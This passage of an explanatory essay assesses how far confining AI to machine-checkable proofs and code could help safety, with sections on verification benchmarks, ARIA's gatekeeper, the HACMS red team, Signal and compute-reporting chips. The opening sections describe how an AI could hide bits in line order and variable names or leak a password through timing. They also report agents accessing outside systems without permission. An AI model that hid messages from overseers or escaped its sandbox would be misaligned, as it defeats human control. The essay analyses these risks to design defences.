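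The number of bits grows quickly. Suppose a program contains 40 pairs of neighbouring lines that could go in either order, which gives the AI 40 bits. If it also has 20 variables, and the AI can pick each name from a list of 32, each name carries five bits (2^5 = 32), which adds another 100. The total of 140 bits is enough to hide a 128-bit encryption key. If each line of the Fermat proof offered one free choice between two options, the whole proof could carry 1.6 megabytes, about as much text as three novels.

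Hidden bits do no harm unless something responds to them. A person might read a persuasive comment, or another AI might later read the code or learn from it. An attacker might also benefit without any message. For example, if two programs both meet the specification but one takes slightly longer when a digit of a password is correct, the AI can choose that one, whose timing leaks the password.

People can remove much of this freedom. For a theorem, they may need only the verdict, so they can store the proof where only checking programs can read it. For software, they need the program itself, but a simple trusted tool can delete the comments, put the lines in a standard order and rename the variables by a fixed rule. In the example above, this removes all 140 bits. Anthropic removed the agents' comments from the Fermat proof before publishing it, but only because the comments were full of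 bookkeeping.

The deeper choices, such as which algorithm to use or how to arrange the data in memory, are harder to remove. No tool can rewrite every pair of equivalent programs into the same form, because comparing those forms would then show whether any two programs always behave alike, which Rice's theorem rules out. People can settle some of these choices in the specification, but that gives them more work and may make the program slower.

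### Checking the product without checking the process

A proof shows that the finished product meets its specification, but not what the AI did while making it. The kernel would accept the same proof whether the AI worked on one computer or broke into a thousand others to speed up its search. In 2026, AI agents working on machine-scored tasks accessed outside systems without permission, which is behaviour that a check of the result can't detect.

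Comparator's sandbox contains the submitted code only while it compiles, which takes hours at most. The Claude agents had been working on the Fermat proof for 11 days before anyone ran comparator, and Anthropic would have needed other methods to find out what they did in that time. Scoring an AI only on the result also gives it no reason to avoid a harmful shortcut, and could teach it to look for one.

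People therefore have to control the process separately. They can run the prover on a machine with no network connection, limit its computing power, let out only the proof file, and use equipment it can't alter to record what it does. Some of these rules are easy to state exactly, such as "no data leaves this machine except through this one channel", and engineers can enforce them partly by leaving out hardware that would allow other channels. The rule people care about most is that the AI do nothing harmful while it works, but they can't state that rule exactly. They can only look through the records for signs of trouble, which is a much weaker check than the one they apply to the proof.

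## Estimating how much useful work can be machine-checked

A proof checker helps only with work that people can state in a form it can check. To estimate how much confinement would achieve for a particular job, people can break the job into tasks, decide how strong a check each task allows, and add up the time taken by tasks whose results can be proved correct.

### How the unchecked share limits the gain

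Suppose a hospital wants a program that calculates drug doses, and building it without AI would take, say, 100 days.

| Task | Days | Best available check |
|---|---|---|
| Ask doctors and nurses what they need | 25 | Human judgement |
| Choose the dosing rules from medical evidence | 20 | Clinical trials and human judgement |
| Write code that applies the rules | 30 | Proof |
| Design the screens | 15 | Human judgement |
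| Try the program on a ward | 10 | Observation |

Only the code can have a proof. If an AI writes and proves it ten times as fast as the programmers could write it, the coding takes 3 days instead of 30. The whole job then takes 73 days instead of 100, so the hospital finishes 1.37 times as fast.

In general, let f be the share of the original time that goes into checkable tasks, and let s be how many times faster the AI does them. The other tasks still take 1 − f of the original time, and the checkable ones now take f/s, so the overall gain is

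1 / ((1 − f) + f/s).

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law and use it to predict how much extra processors will speed up a program. However large s becomes, the gain can't exceed 1/(1 − f), which is 2 if half of a job is checkable. An AI that finished the hospital's code instantly would still leave 70 days of other work, for a gain of 1.43.

| Checkable share f | AI 10 times faster | AI 100 times faster | Limit |
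|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| 50% | 1.82 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

A faster AI therefore makes a big difference only when nearly all of the job is checkable.

The formula leaves out the time people spend writing and reviewing the specification. If that time is a share w of the original time, the gain is 1/((1 − f) + f/s + w). If the hospital spends 8 days on the specification, the job takes 81 days and the gain falls to 1.23. If it spends 27 days, it saves no time.

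The formula also compares two ways of doing the same job, so it leaves out work that nobody would have attempted without AI. It also counts days rather than value. If the staff choose a dangerous dosing rule, it will harm patients even if the code applies it correctly.

### The record in mathematics

Mathematics should have the largest checkable share of any field, because people can in principle state almost any theorem in Lean, but practice falls short of that. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results, after posing about 4,000 problems to an unreleased model. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that about 42% of the main results had Lean code.

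If each family answers one problem, the model solved about 9% of the problems it tried. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of failures too, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Without them, outsiders can't tell which kinds of mathematics the model handles well.

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts a day after the release. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) attributes all three withdrawals to one sign error, which broke an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 more, repairing some proofs and correcting some claims, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Lean is very good at catching errors like a wrong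 sign. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, said OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first. Under confinement, people would not accept the other manuscripts until Lean had checked them.

The 42% figure is probably too high. Kevin Buzzard counted 38 results out of 290 whose Lean code doesn't state the main theorem. If his count covers the same results, excluding those 38 would lower the figure to a little over 36%. The share may also vary a lot between fields. Buzzard looked at thirty manuscripts in his own area, number theory, and told New Scientist that seven seemed relevant to him and only one had a Lean verification.

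OpenAI may not have finished formalizing the rest. Its model took about 88 hours to find the Navier–Stokes proof and only 17 to formalize and verify it, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. The model wrote Lean code for every result in a smaller release, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. But Infobae still reported the 42% figure in late November, and in some fields authors lacked the Lean definitions they needed to state their theorems.

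Algebraic geometry was one of the largest of these gaps until November, when Axiom Math announced that it had formalized the Stacks Project, a reference work that mathematicians have been writing together since 2005. Mehta reports in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* that Axiom's AI agents turned the work's roughly 7,654 pages into about 16 million lines of Lean, or some 2,100 lines per page. Authors in the field can now use these definitions instead of writing their own, which raises f and lowers w.

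Someone still has to check the definitions. If they make up 2% of the code, as they did for the classification of simple groups, there are 320,000 lines of them, which would take 3,200 hours to read at 100 lines an hour. Many readers can share this work. The successful proofs are also some evidence that the definitions are right, as they were for the simple groups, and the evidence is stronger here because many theorems depend on the same definitions.

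How much this speeds up mathematics depends on what people want from a theorem. An engineer who only needs to know that a bound holds can use it as soon as Lean accepts the proof, so f is close to 1. A mathematician who wants to understand the result still has most of the work to do. Melissa Lee of Monash University wrote that a colleague could not understand OpenAI's paper on one of the colleague's favourite problems, and mathematicians expect that understanding the whole release could take months or years. Lean also can't check whether a result is new or important.

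Several mathematicians suggested to Scientific American that the model had posed some of the questions itself, because they doubted that anyone at OpenAI had thought of questions so specific or so contrary to what experts believed. OpenAI did not answer the magazine's question about this. If the mathematicians are right, OpenAI gave up the main safeguard of the provability oracle, which is that people choose the theorem.

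### The record in software

*Vericoding* means having an AI write both a program and a proof that the program meets a given specification. To test this, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) assembled 12,504 specifications in *A benchmark for vericoding*: 7,141 in Lean, 3,029 in the language Dafny and 2,334 for Verus, a tool that verifies Rust programs. Dafny and Verus use automatic solvers for much of the proof, so less of it has to be written out than in Lean.

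One task is to write a function that adds two numbers stored as lists of binary digits. The specification requires the answer to be a list of 0s and 1s whose value is the sum of the two numbers. Other tasks come from programming exercises, the documentation of numerical software and earlier benchmarks. Bursuc and colleagues deleted any existing solutions and used AI systems to translate many specifications from one language to another.

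Nine general-purpose AI models received each specification, with blanks for the code and the proof. A script rejected answers that used known tricks, such as assuming a contradiction, and the language's checker then tested the rest. If an answer failed, the model received the error messages and tried again, up to five times on most tasks.

| Language | Best single model | Solved by at least one of nine models |
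|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 67.5% | 82.2% |
| Rust with Verus | 30.9% | 44.3% |
| Lean | 17.9% | 26.8% |

The success rates Tegmark quoted in his talk come from the right-hand column, so they overstate what any one model could do. The rise from 68% to 96% at proving existing code correct does too, because it compares one model's score with the score of all the models together. The best single model reached 89%, which is still a large improvement in about a year.

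Bursuc and colleagues also inspected a random sample of the successful answers. The specification was too weak in about 9% of them and a poor translation of the original in another 15%. So in roughly a quarter of the sample, the proof was valid but the program may not have been what the original author wanted.

The low scores in Lean have since risen. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (Yao, 2026) retested 423 of the Lean tasks, which were only slightly easier than the full set. In the original set-up, with its reasoning mode off, GPT-5.4 solved 24.6% of them, barely more than the 22.5% that GPT-5 had solved in 2025. Yao then let the model reason before answering, see its earlier attempts and search Lean's mathematical library. It solved 60.3% of the tasks within ten calls to the model and 95.0% within 50. GPT-5.4-mini, a smaller model, reached only 57.0%.

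Suppose the hospital's code consisted of tasks like these, and that programmers had to do any that the AI failed. With a success rate of 27%, the AI could take over about 8 of the 30 days, and the gain would be only 1.09 even if it worked instantly. With a rate of 95%, it could take over 28.5 days, for a gain of 1.40. A 100% success rate would raise the gain only to 1.43, so better provers would hardly help. To gain much more, the hospital would have to find a way to prove things about its other tasks.

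Most of the benchmark's programs need fewer than 100 lines, and real programs are much larger. The operating-system kernel seL4 has about 8,700 lines of C. Its developers reported that the original proof took about 20 person-years, including nine spent on general tools and libraries. At that rate, 100 lines would take one person about 12 weeks. Yao estimates that giving GPT-5.4 ten calls on each of the 423 tasks cost $65, or about 15 cents per task.

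The comparison makes the AI look more capable than it is, because 87 separate small programs are easier to verify than a kernel. Each part of a kernel has to preserve facts that the other parts rely on, for example that every stored memory address leads to the right kind of object, so a change in one place can break proofs in many others. Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem consists of thousands of theorems that build on one another, which suggests that AI agents can manage this kind of dependence when the goal is fixed. It is less clear how well they would do on a kernel, where engineers may have to revise the goal as they go. The startup &Truth is building AI that it hopes will verify software in hours or days instead of years, according to Metz in the New York Times.

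The benchmark includes no chip designs, so its scores are a poor guide to hardware. Chip makers were using machines to check much of their arithmetic before language models existed. AI can increase s for that work, but f was already high.

### Why software is harder to bring in than mathematics

A software project usually begins with a rough idea of what users want, rather than the exact statement that usually comes with an open problem in mathematics. Metz similarly notes that someone has to write down how each application should behave before an AI can verify it, whereas the rules of mathematics have been settled for centuries.

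The vericoding benchmark avoids this difficulty by supplying the specification. Bursuc and colleagues found that adding an English description did not significantly improve the results, but they scored the answers only against the formal specification. Their finding therefore doesn't show that a formal specification is enough, because a program that was closer to the description would not have scored higher.

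A theorem stays proved, but software changes after it is verified. A company may update an application every week, and each update may need a new proof and sometimes a new specification. Attackers and ordinary users will also do things the designers never considered. If a specification covers only passwords of up to 100 characters, its proof offers no protection against someone who enters one with a million.

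Part of the gap between mathematics and software comes from a shortage of training material, which is easier to fix. Bursuc and colleagues think models scored low in Lean mostly because they had been trained on theorems instead of programs. The largest theorem-proving set they list has 183,000 tasks, while the two earlier vericoding sets they list have fewer than 200 each. Yao's results suggest that better tools and more attempts can make up for much of this shortage.

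### Valuable work that stays outside

The hospital's other tasks are typical of the work that confinement leaves to people or less trusted tools. No one can formally prove that a drug works, because that depends on how human bodies respond, which doctors have to learn by treating patients in trials. The same goes for most experimental science. An AI can prove that a program calculates an average correctly, but the measurements have to come from the laboratory.

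Policy falls outside machine-checkable work for a different reason. Ministers may know exactly how a tax change would affect each household's income and still disagree about whether it is fair. Most product design depends on what people find useful or pleasant, and designers learn that by showing them the product.

All of these fields contain some checkable tasks. Mehta mentions researchers in France who used formal verification to find bugs in software that calculates family benefits. Such calculations are well suited to proof because the law already sets who should receive how much. Finding out whether the payments help children requires other methods. If writing the software is 5% of the work of reforming the benefit, getting perfect code instantly would speed up the reform by only about 5%.

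In *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?*, Lorica (2026) and de Moura discuss finance, chemistry, accounting and law as fields where breakthroughs like those in mathematics might come next. Accounting is a strong candidate because much of it consists of written rules about numbers. Chemistry is a weaker candidate because, although an AI could prove that a calculation follows from a model of a molecule, chemists would still have to test whether the real substance behaves as calculated.

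### Whether usable specifications will exist

The optimists and the doubters disagree mainly about w, the effort of writing the specification. Bursuc and colleagues, who include Tegmark, imagine a future where people write only specifications and AI does all the programming. Tegmark went further in his talk, saying that tools people can control could do much of what they want from AI, including curing cancer. De Moura and Lorica discuss a future where software engineers work on specifications instead of code.

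Metz describes the main reason for doubt, which is that designers can't foresee everything that will go wrong once people start using an application. Making proofs easier to produce doesn't help with that. The benchmark also gives reason for doubt, because a quarter of the sampled successes had problems in their specifications, even though these were small exercises whose intended behaviour was unusually clear.

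The optimists' case is strongest where many products can share one specification. If an expert spends a working year, or about 2,000 hours, specifying an encryption standard and a thousand products use it, that is about two hours of work per product. This favours the fields that de Moura names, such as cryptography, compilers and databases. The case is also stronger when a slow, readable program can serve as the specification, as with the file compressor.

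Their case is much weaker for software that one organization orders for its own use. The hospital has to pay for its whole specification, and its staff may not know what they want until they have tried a first version. An AI could draft the specification, but the hospital can't trust an unaligned AI to say what the program should do, so people would still have to review every line. If the draft cut the specification work from 8 days to 3, the gain would rise from 1.23 to only 1.32, because the other tasks would still take 70 days.

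## Using verified software and hardware to reduce AI risk

Specifications are most worth writing when many products share them. A hostile AI would attack some of the most widely shared software, such as encryption, operating systems and the software in network equipment that protects power stations. Similar software keeps an AI inside its sandbox. A confined AI could help make these systems provably free of certain faults.

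### ARIA's plan for a gatekeeper

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds ambitious research for the British government, began with a bigger goal. Its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme started under David Dalrymple, the davidad who thinks people can keep a boxed AI ignorant of them. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, proposed a *gatekeeper* that would let an AI run something like a power grid only if it came with a proof that it would stay within agreed limits. The plan had three parts:

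1. Experts and AI models write a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world and a specification of what counts as safe. People review every change.
2. Developers train a neural network to do the job, in a form that makes proofs about it easier.
3. A powerful AI searches for a proof that the network meets the specification, and a verified checker tests the proof.

One sample specification requires a less than 1 in 10,000 chance that the AI harms someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing.

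A short proof can cover an unlimited time. Suppose a network controls the cooling in a computer hall. Each minute, it removes at least a tenth of any deviation from the target temperature, and outside heat adds at most 1 degree. If the deviation is at most 10 degrees now, it will be at most 0.9 × 10 + 1 = 10 degrees a minute later. The same step applies to every later minute, so the deviation never exceeds 10 degrees. But if a heatwave can add 2 degrees a minute, the deviation could reach 11 degrees, and the proof would no longer apply to the building because its assumption about outside heat would be false.

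Dalrymple hoped that governments and companies would agree to use superhuman AI only inside such systems. His simplified game-theoretic model suggested that they could have reason to keep the agreement if making unrestricted AI safe to release took less than 15 years and the guarded systems provided more than 5% of unrestricted AI's economic value in the meantime.

### Why ARIA changed course

In November 2025, shortly before applications closed, ARIA ended its search for a team for the machine-learning part of the plan. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple says he would probably have chosen nobody. Every leading model of the past year had exceeded his expectations, so he thought AI companies would soon develop many of the necessary skills anyway.

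Nora Ammann later took over as director. Her new programme thesis of May 2026, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, gives two reasons for the change of direction. One is this faster progress, which led ARIA to move the £18 million set aside for machine learning into tools for writing and checking proofs. The other is that a timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme now tries to make society harder to harm.

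ARIA's programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, says that ARIA had planned for a world in which the riskiest AI might not become openly available, and that events have disproved this hypothesis. ARIA cancelled a funding call for uses such as power grids and prioritised cybersecurity. Its 2026 call funds some teams to build and verify critical software and others to attack it.

ARIA changed course before testing a complete gatekeeper, so neither reason shows that one wouldn't work. The lack of agreement is the more serious problem for the original plan. A gatekeeper restrains only the AI behind it, so one developer who refuses to use it can still cause a disaster. Verified software, by contrast, protects its owner whatever other developers do.

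### What the hackers could not do

ARIA's new direction draws on HACMS (High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems), a programme at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Kathleen Fisher, who led HACMS, now runs ARIA. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes how a "red team" of professional hackers spent six weeks attacking drones and other vehicles, with full access to the source code. They found serious weaknesses in every vehicle. In one test they took control of a small quadcopter in flight and crashed its operator's computer.

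Engineers then rebuilt the quadcopter's software. They proved that it used memory safely, that it ignored any message that was malformed or lacked valid credentials, and that it would eventually act on every valid message that reached it. The red team spent another six weeks on the new version and could not break in by radio.

The next test is more relevant to confining an AI. The engineers put the verified seL4 kernel on the quadcopter and on a Boeing helicopter large enough for two pilots. The kernel divided a computer into two partitions, one for the critical code and one for ordinary Linux software that ran a camera. The red team received full administrator rights in the Linux partition, which put them in much the same position as a hostile AI that controls everything inside its sandbox. They destroyed the camera software while the quadcopter was flying, but they could not escape the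 partition or disrupt the flight.

One team found no way out in six weeks, but a stronger AI might find one. The rules excluded physical access, and the researchers assumed that the hardware was correct, which Spectre later undermined. It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the proofs. The original quadcopter had almost no security, so requiring credentials would have helped even without a proof.

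### What a verified firewall would guarantee

Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a verified firewall. Power grids, water systems and air traffic control once used dedicated wires for connections that now run over the internet. A small device at each end could protect such a connection.

For a water plant, the specification might be that the plant's device passes on a message only if the control room's device sent it, nobody has altered it, and the plant's device has not already passed it on. Engineers could prove that the device meets this specification, and also that no message can let an attacker take over the device. Both proofs would assume that nobody can forge the control room's digital signature without its secret key. Cryptographers have good reasons to believe this about the signatures in common use, but they haven't proved it.

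Even with a perfect proof, several attacks would remain:

- An attacker who controls the operator's computer can send a harmful command through the genuine device.
- A thief who copies the secret key can sign anything.
- Someone who floods or cuts the connection can stop all messages.
- An infected USB stick can reach the plant's computers without passing through the firewall.

Engineers could block some harmful commands by setting limits, such as a maximum dose of chlorine, but they would need to know the right limit for every situation, including emergencies.

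### How far the verification of Signal has got

The effort to verify the messaging app Signal shows how much larger these proof projects have become. Signal, Tegmark's Beneficial AI Foundation and Lean's developers announced the project, called Signal Shot, in April 2026, according to de Moura. It aims to verify Signal's *protocol* (the rules for exchanging keys and messages) and the code that implements it. *Open tools and standards for scaling software verification* (Tegmark, 2026) lists the stages. The team first proves that the protocol resists a stated kind of attacker and, separately, that individual functions compute the right results. It then has to connect these two sets of proofs and extend them to whole sessions. In April many specifications and proofs were still missing.

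In November 2026, Kohli and Chaudhuri announced in *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* that AI agents at Google DeepMind had verified Signal's core cryptographic protections down to the machine instructions. According to ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026), the work took four weeks, and human experts reviewed every specification. Because the agents verified the compiled program, the proofs do not depend on the compiler being correct.

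Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* reports 1.2 million lines of Lean about the protocol and 5.3 million about the instructions, although DeepMind's own summary gives "over three million". According to Libnanews' *Signal*, people still have to trust about 26,000 lines of specifications and descriptions of the machine. At 100 lines an hour, one person could read those in about 260 hours, but would need more than 30 working years to read 6.5 million lines of proof.

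The proofs assume that the basic cryptographic components work as intended, and they cover Signal's protocol library but not the whole app or the phone. Signal keeps changing its keys, so a spy who copies a key once should eventually lose access, though one who still has access to the phone can keep reading messages.

Four weeks may also understate the effort such verification usually takes. UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol* reports that Signal had already verified parts of its code, which sped up the work, and that DeepMind has not disclosed the cost. The proofs will need maintenance as the code changes. iTnews' *Comms app Signal adds quantum-proof encryption protocol layer* reports that Signal already reruns some of its earlier proofs every time a developer submits a change.

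### Chips that report how much computing an AI uses

Omohundro argues that provably secure chips would let people firmly limit how much computing an AI can use and control whether it can copy itself. They could also help enforce an agreement between countries that don't trust each other.

Suppose two countries agree that no data centre may perform more than 10^26 operations in 100 days. Each AI chip could contain a small circuit that counts operations and signs the total with a secret key. Inspectors would check the signatures and add up the totals. Engineers could prove that no software on the chip can change the count or read the key, and that the report contains only the total. The last proof matters because neither country would accept a monitor that could copy its models or data. Omohundro suggests a similar design for sensors that transmit only when they detect an event named in a treaty.

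If each chip performs 10^15 operations a second, 10,000 chips would perform about 8.6 × 10^25 in 100 days, which is within the limit. With 20,000 chips the total would be 1.7 × 10^26, and the owner would have to hide about 42% of it.

The owner can't do that through software if the proofs are right, but could open the chips and alter the counters, or extract the keys and sign false totals. A factory could also add a hidden circuit that isn't in the verified design. As with Dickson's DNA synthesizer, inspectors couldn't easily tell whether a chip matched that design. Ammann lists this general problem as unsolved.

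Inspectors could respond by taking apart a few chips at random. If the owner has altered 42% of its chips, the chance that ten random chips are all genuine is 0.58^10, or about 0.4%. Hiding a small amount of computing is easier. If only 1% of the chips are altered, the inspectors need to check about 300 to have a 95% chance of finding one. These figures hold only if the inspectors can recognise an altered chip and the owner has declared every chip. Random sampling of declared chips would miss a secret data centre full of unmonitored ones.

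### Whether better provers help attackers more

Omohundro expects AI to make verified systems quick and cheap to build, which would favour defenders. Provers have improved greatly since he wrote that in 2024. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* describes a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude and written in about 17 million lines of Lean. But Omohundro also counts mathematical attacks on cryptography among the dangers, and an AI that is good at proofs may also be good at those attacks.

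DeepMind's test of its system shows that the same tool can help both attackers and defenders. Its researchers reintroduced two previously fixed bugs into a copy of Signal's code, and the system proved that both versions were insecure. An attacker could run the same kind of search on somebody else's program. *Automated formal analysis of Signal's Double Ratchet* (Cheval, Jacomme and Richards, 2026) also reports both attacks and security proofs for part of the protocol.

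A simple model shows when shared tools help whom. Suppose a program has 20 exploitable flaws, and attackers and defenders each have the same independent chance p of finding any one of them. The attackers can use a flaw if they find it and the defenders miss it, which has probability p(1 − p). The chance that they end up with at least one usable flaw is

1 − (1 − p(1 − p))^20.

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Chance that attackers have a usable flaw |
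|---|---|
| 10% | 85% |
| 50% | 99.7% |
| 90% | 85% |
| 99% | 18% |

Better tools for finding flaws help attackers at first, and defenders benefit only once the tools find nearly all of them. In practice, both sides would often find the same flaws, so defenders could repair them, but attackers could exploit them until the repairs were installed. A proof rules out the faults it covers, so there is no race to find them. Attackers then have to look for a mistake in the specification or the trusted base, or choose a different target.

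### Old software that nobody has verified

Swarat Chaudhuri of DeepMind says his team has "a long distance to go" before it can verify all the world's software, according to The Indian Express' *Google DeepMind used AI to test Signal’s encryption*.

Fisher and colleagues advised against verifying existing code, because researchers have to work out what it was meant to do, whereas engineers can write new code with the proof in mind. AI has weakened that advice, since Signal's library was existing code. In *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST* (2026), AI agents also completed 22 proofs about parts of a widely used compression library. But an attacker once compromised that library through its release and build process, which proofs of memory safety would not have prevented.

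Isolating old software is often quicker than proving it correct. On the HACMS helicopter, the engineers left the Linux software unverified and isolated it with verified software. Fisher and colleagues compare this to strengthening an old building against earthquakes. Isolation works well for a water plant, where a hacked office computer does limited damage if it can't reach the pumps. It protects a hospital's patient records less well, because an attacker who takes over the old records program already has access to the records.

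### Attacks that need no software bug

An AI could persuade an employee to hand over a password, or pay someone to carry a disk out of the building. Omohundro wants both secure computers and social institutions that resist manipulation, but nobody has a formal definition of manipulation that distinguishes it from honest argument.

A critic also suggested to Omohundro that a hostile AI could avoid protected infrastructure by building its own, underground or off the planet. Omohundro agreed that hidden AIs could be a huge problem. His long-term solution requires every AI to run on one proven infrastructure, which would require even wider agreement than the gatekeeper that ARIA stopped counting on. He thinks the period before that infrastructure exists will be the most dangerous.

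### Which threats become smaller

Verification is most useful against remote attacks that exploit software faults, including an AI's attempts to break out of its sandbox. It can help people detect when a large, declared data centre exceeds a limit on computing, provided they also inspect the chips. It does little against persuasion, theft by insiders or physical attack.

Preventing remote attacks is worthwhile even if other kinds of attack remain possible. HACMS focused on remote attacks because one attacker can hit many systems at once over a wide area, while physical attacks on the same scale take far more resources. A hostile AI that can't get in through software has to recruit people or move equipment, which is slower and gives others more chances to notice. How much this reduces the risk depends on how many important systems run the verified code before such an AI exists.

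## Whether an AI limited to mathematics and code could make a decisive contribution to AI safety

Verified software can make a hostile AI easier to contain, but it doesn't make any AI trustworthy. Some people hope a confined AI could do more by proving a theorem that changes whether advanced AI turns out to be safe.

In a 2021 debate with the safety researcher Richard Ngo, Eliezer Yudkowsky said that if an AI could perform a *pivotal act* just by proving theorems, without having to explain them to people, building that AI would become "the obvious line of research to pursue". "Pivotal act" is his term for an action that changes the world enough to prevent an AI catastrophe. The forum post *Pivotal acts from Math AIs* quotes the exchange.

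Yudkowsky gave a deliberately far-fetched example in which aliens promise an aligned superintelligence to anyone who gives them a machine-readable proof of the ABC conjecture, a statement about whole numbers that he took to be only mildly beyond human reach. People could try to build a "shallow" prover, which would remember a huge number of proof patterns and search very deeply, but would understand mathematics less well than humans do. He thought it might be much easier to build a prover without goals of its own than a general AI without them. He wasn't sure this would work, and said he wouldn't know how to build such a prover without killing everybody.

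In this example, a fact about numbers leads to safety only because of the aliens. To meet Yudkowsky's challenge, someone has to find a theorem that would lead to safety without them.

### Why a perfect prover might save only a month

Bob, the MIRI researcher who argues with Alice about the provability oracle, doesn't think there is a theorem whose proof would save the world. Alice suggests asking the oracle whether the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, has a proof. When Bob asks how that would save the world, she says the oracle could take mathematics further than humans would in two hundred years. He replies that she is only adding to a big pool of knowledge, as people do when they want their favourite project to count as decisive.

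Bob then estimates how much the oracle would have helped his own field. He says MIRI's researchers rarely know exactly which theorem they want without also knowing whether it is true, and the periods he can recall lasted only about seven days each. He estimates that if everyone had had the oracle from the start, some fields of mathematics would be decades ahead, but his would be ahead by a week or a month. Saving a month in ten years would mean that less than 1% of the work was checkable, so by Amdahl's law even an instant prover would speed up the field by less than 1%.

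### Kosoy's case for better provers

Vanessa Kosoy was more hopeful in 2024, after Google DeepMind's AlphaProof had solved olympiad problems in Lean. She works on *agent foundations*, a mathematical part of AI alignment that tries to define exactly things like goals, trust and good decisions. She agrees with Bob that much of the work is searching for the right definitions, but she calls proof "a critical arc in the loop".

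In this loop, a researcher proposes a definition, checks whether the theorem they want follows from it, and revises the definition if it doesn't. If thinking of a definition takes one day and testing it takes nine, an instant prover would let the researcher try ten times as many definitions. If thinking takes nine days and testing takes one, the researcher could try only 1.1 times as many. Bob's account of MIRI fits the second case, and Kosoy's hopes depend on something closer to the first.

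One researcher on tiling agents gave a different reason why AI had not helped much, saying that language models were worse than useless for this work because they tend to invent convincing false proofs. Accepting only proofs that pass Lean's checker removes that problem, so confinement could help this researcher even if AI became no better at mathematics. If the AI can't prove a conjecture, the researcher can also ask for a disproof, since a counterexample often shows how to repair a definition.

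Kosoy also thinks that proof assistants are a relatively safe way to turn AI's growing abilities into progress on alignment. She expects these tools to do little to speed up AI development directly, because proving theorems isn't the main way developers make progress. Critics replied that the methods for training a prover could improve general AI, and DeepMind had already tried a general reasoning system on the same olympiad problems. Kosoy had limited her support to a hypothetical project that would keep its methods secret and use its prover only for safety. A critic doubted that such a project could afford enough computing power outside a large company.

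AI companies have since trained strong provers anyway, as part of their general models. A safety researcher who uses one of them adds little to the risk that worried Kosoy's critics, though training a stronger prover for safety work would still add to it.

### A theorem about trust between an AI and its successors

Agent foundations has candidates for an important theorem. One concerns how an AI that builds a better version of itself could be sure that the new version is safe.

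Suppose an AI acts only when it can prove, from a set of axioms T, that the action is safe. It plans to build a successor that follows the same rule. Before it approves the successor, it needs to know that any action the successor proves safe really is safe. For a particular button, it has to prove from T:

If T proves that pressing the button is safe, then pressing the button is safe.

Löb's theorem (1955) implies that T can prove this sentence, trivial as it sounds, only if T can already prove that pressing the button is safe. The AI would therefore have to work out in advance whether each of its successor's actions is safe, which defeats much of the purpose of building a successor.

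The AI could instead adopt an extra axiom stating that T is reliable. It could then trust a successor that uses only T, but that successor couldn't trust another one like itself. An AI that starts with five such axioms, each stating that T and the axioms below it are reliable, can approve a chain of five successors, each with weaker axioms than the last. A satisfactory theory of tiling agents would let the chain continue without this weakening.

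Such a theory would show how a safety rule could survive an AI's changes to itself, but not which rule to give it. An AI with harmful goals could use the same theory to preserve them. People would also have to connect the theory to neural networks, which don't choose their actions by proving theorems. The tiling researcher hopes the theory would also explain when people can justifiably trust an AI, which would give alignment an exact target. Such an explanation would come much closer to meeting Yudkowsky's challenge, but nobody has yet stated it as a theorem that a prover could attempt.

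A commenter in *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom* thinks that many problems in agent foundations are either ill-defined or too hard, and a working mathematician agreed. Proofs about programs in general are hard because programs are varied and complicated. Other problems need more philosophy before anyone can state them. For example, a theory of decisions may need an account of what would follow if a false mathematical statement were true, and there is no agreement on what properties a good account should have.

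### A theorem about what an AI will learn

Another candidate is a guarantee that an AI will learn to do what people want. Mathematicians often state such guarantees as a limit on *regret*, which is how much worse a learner does than if it had followed the best policy from the start.

Suppose a proof shows that an AI assistant's total regret after n decisions is at most 2√n points. After 10,000 decisions it has lost at most 200 points, or 0.02 per decision. After a million it has lost at most 2,000, or 0.002 per decision. The assistant's average performance therefore approaches the best possible, and people can know this without understanding how it learns.

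A single mistake might be fatal. If an AI has to open one of two doors, one of which is deadly, and nothing distinguishes them, it will choose the deadly one half the time, however well it learns. A guarantee that covers irreversible mistakes therefore needs a further assumption, such as that a human adviser knows which door is deadly. The proof then shows that the AI will be safe if the advice is good and the AI can't corrupt it. The proof assumes both conditions, but whether they hold are two of the things people most want to know about a powerful AI.

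### Proofs about trained networks

A proof about a particular neural network would bear more directly on the AI systems people use. In 2024, Jason Gross and colleagues attempted such proofs for very small transformers, the kind of network behind language models. They had trained these transformers to pick the largest of a few numbers.

Suppose a network of this kind receives four numbers from 0 to 63. The simplest way to prove that it always answers correctly is to run it on every possible input, which takes 64^4 = 16,777,216 runs. With five numbers, it would take more than a billion runs. For a language model that reads 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, the number of possible inputs has about 4,700 digits, so no improvement in provers will make this method practical.

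A shorter proof has to use knowledge of how the network works. Suppose people discover that the network gives each number a score and copies the one with the highest score. They can check that each number from 1 to 63 scores higher than the one before it, then check that the network copies each of the 64 numbers correctly. These 127 checks replace nearly 17 million runs.

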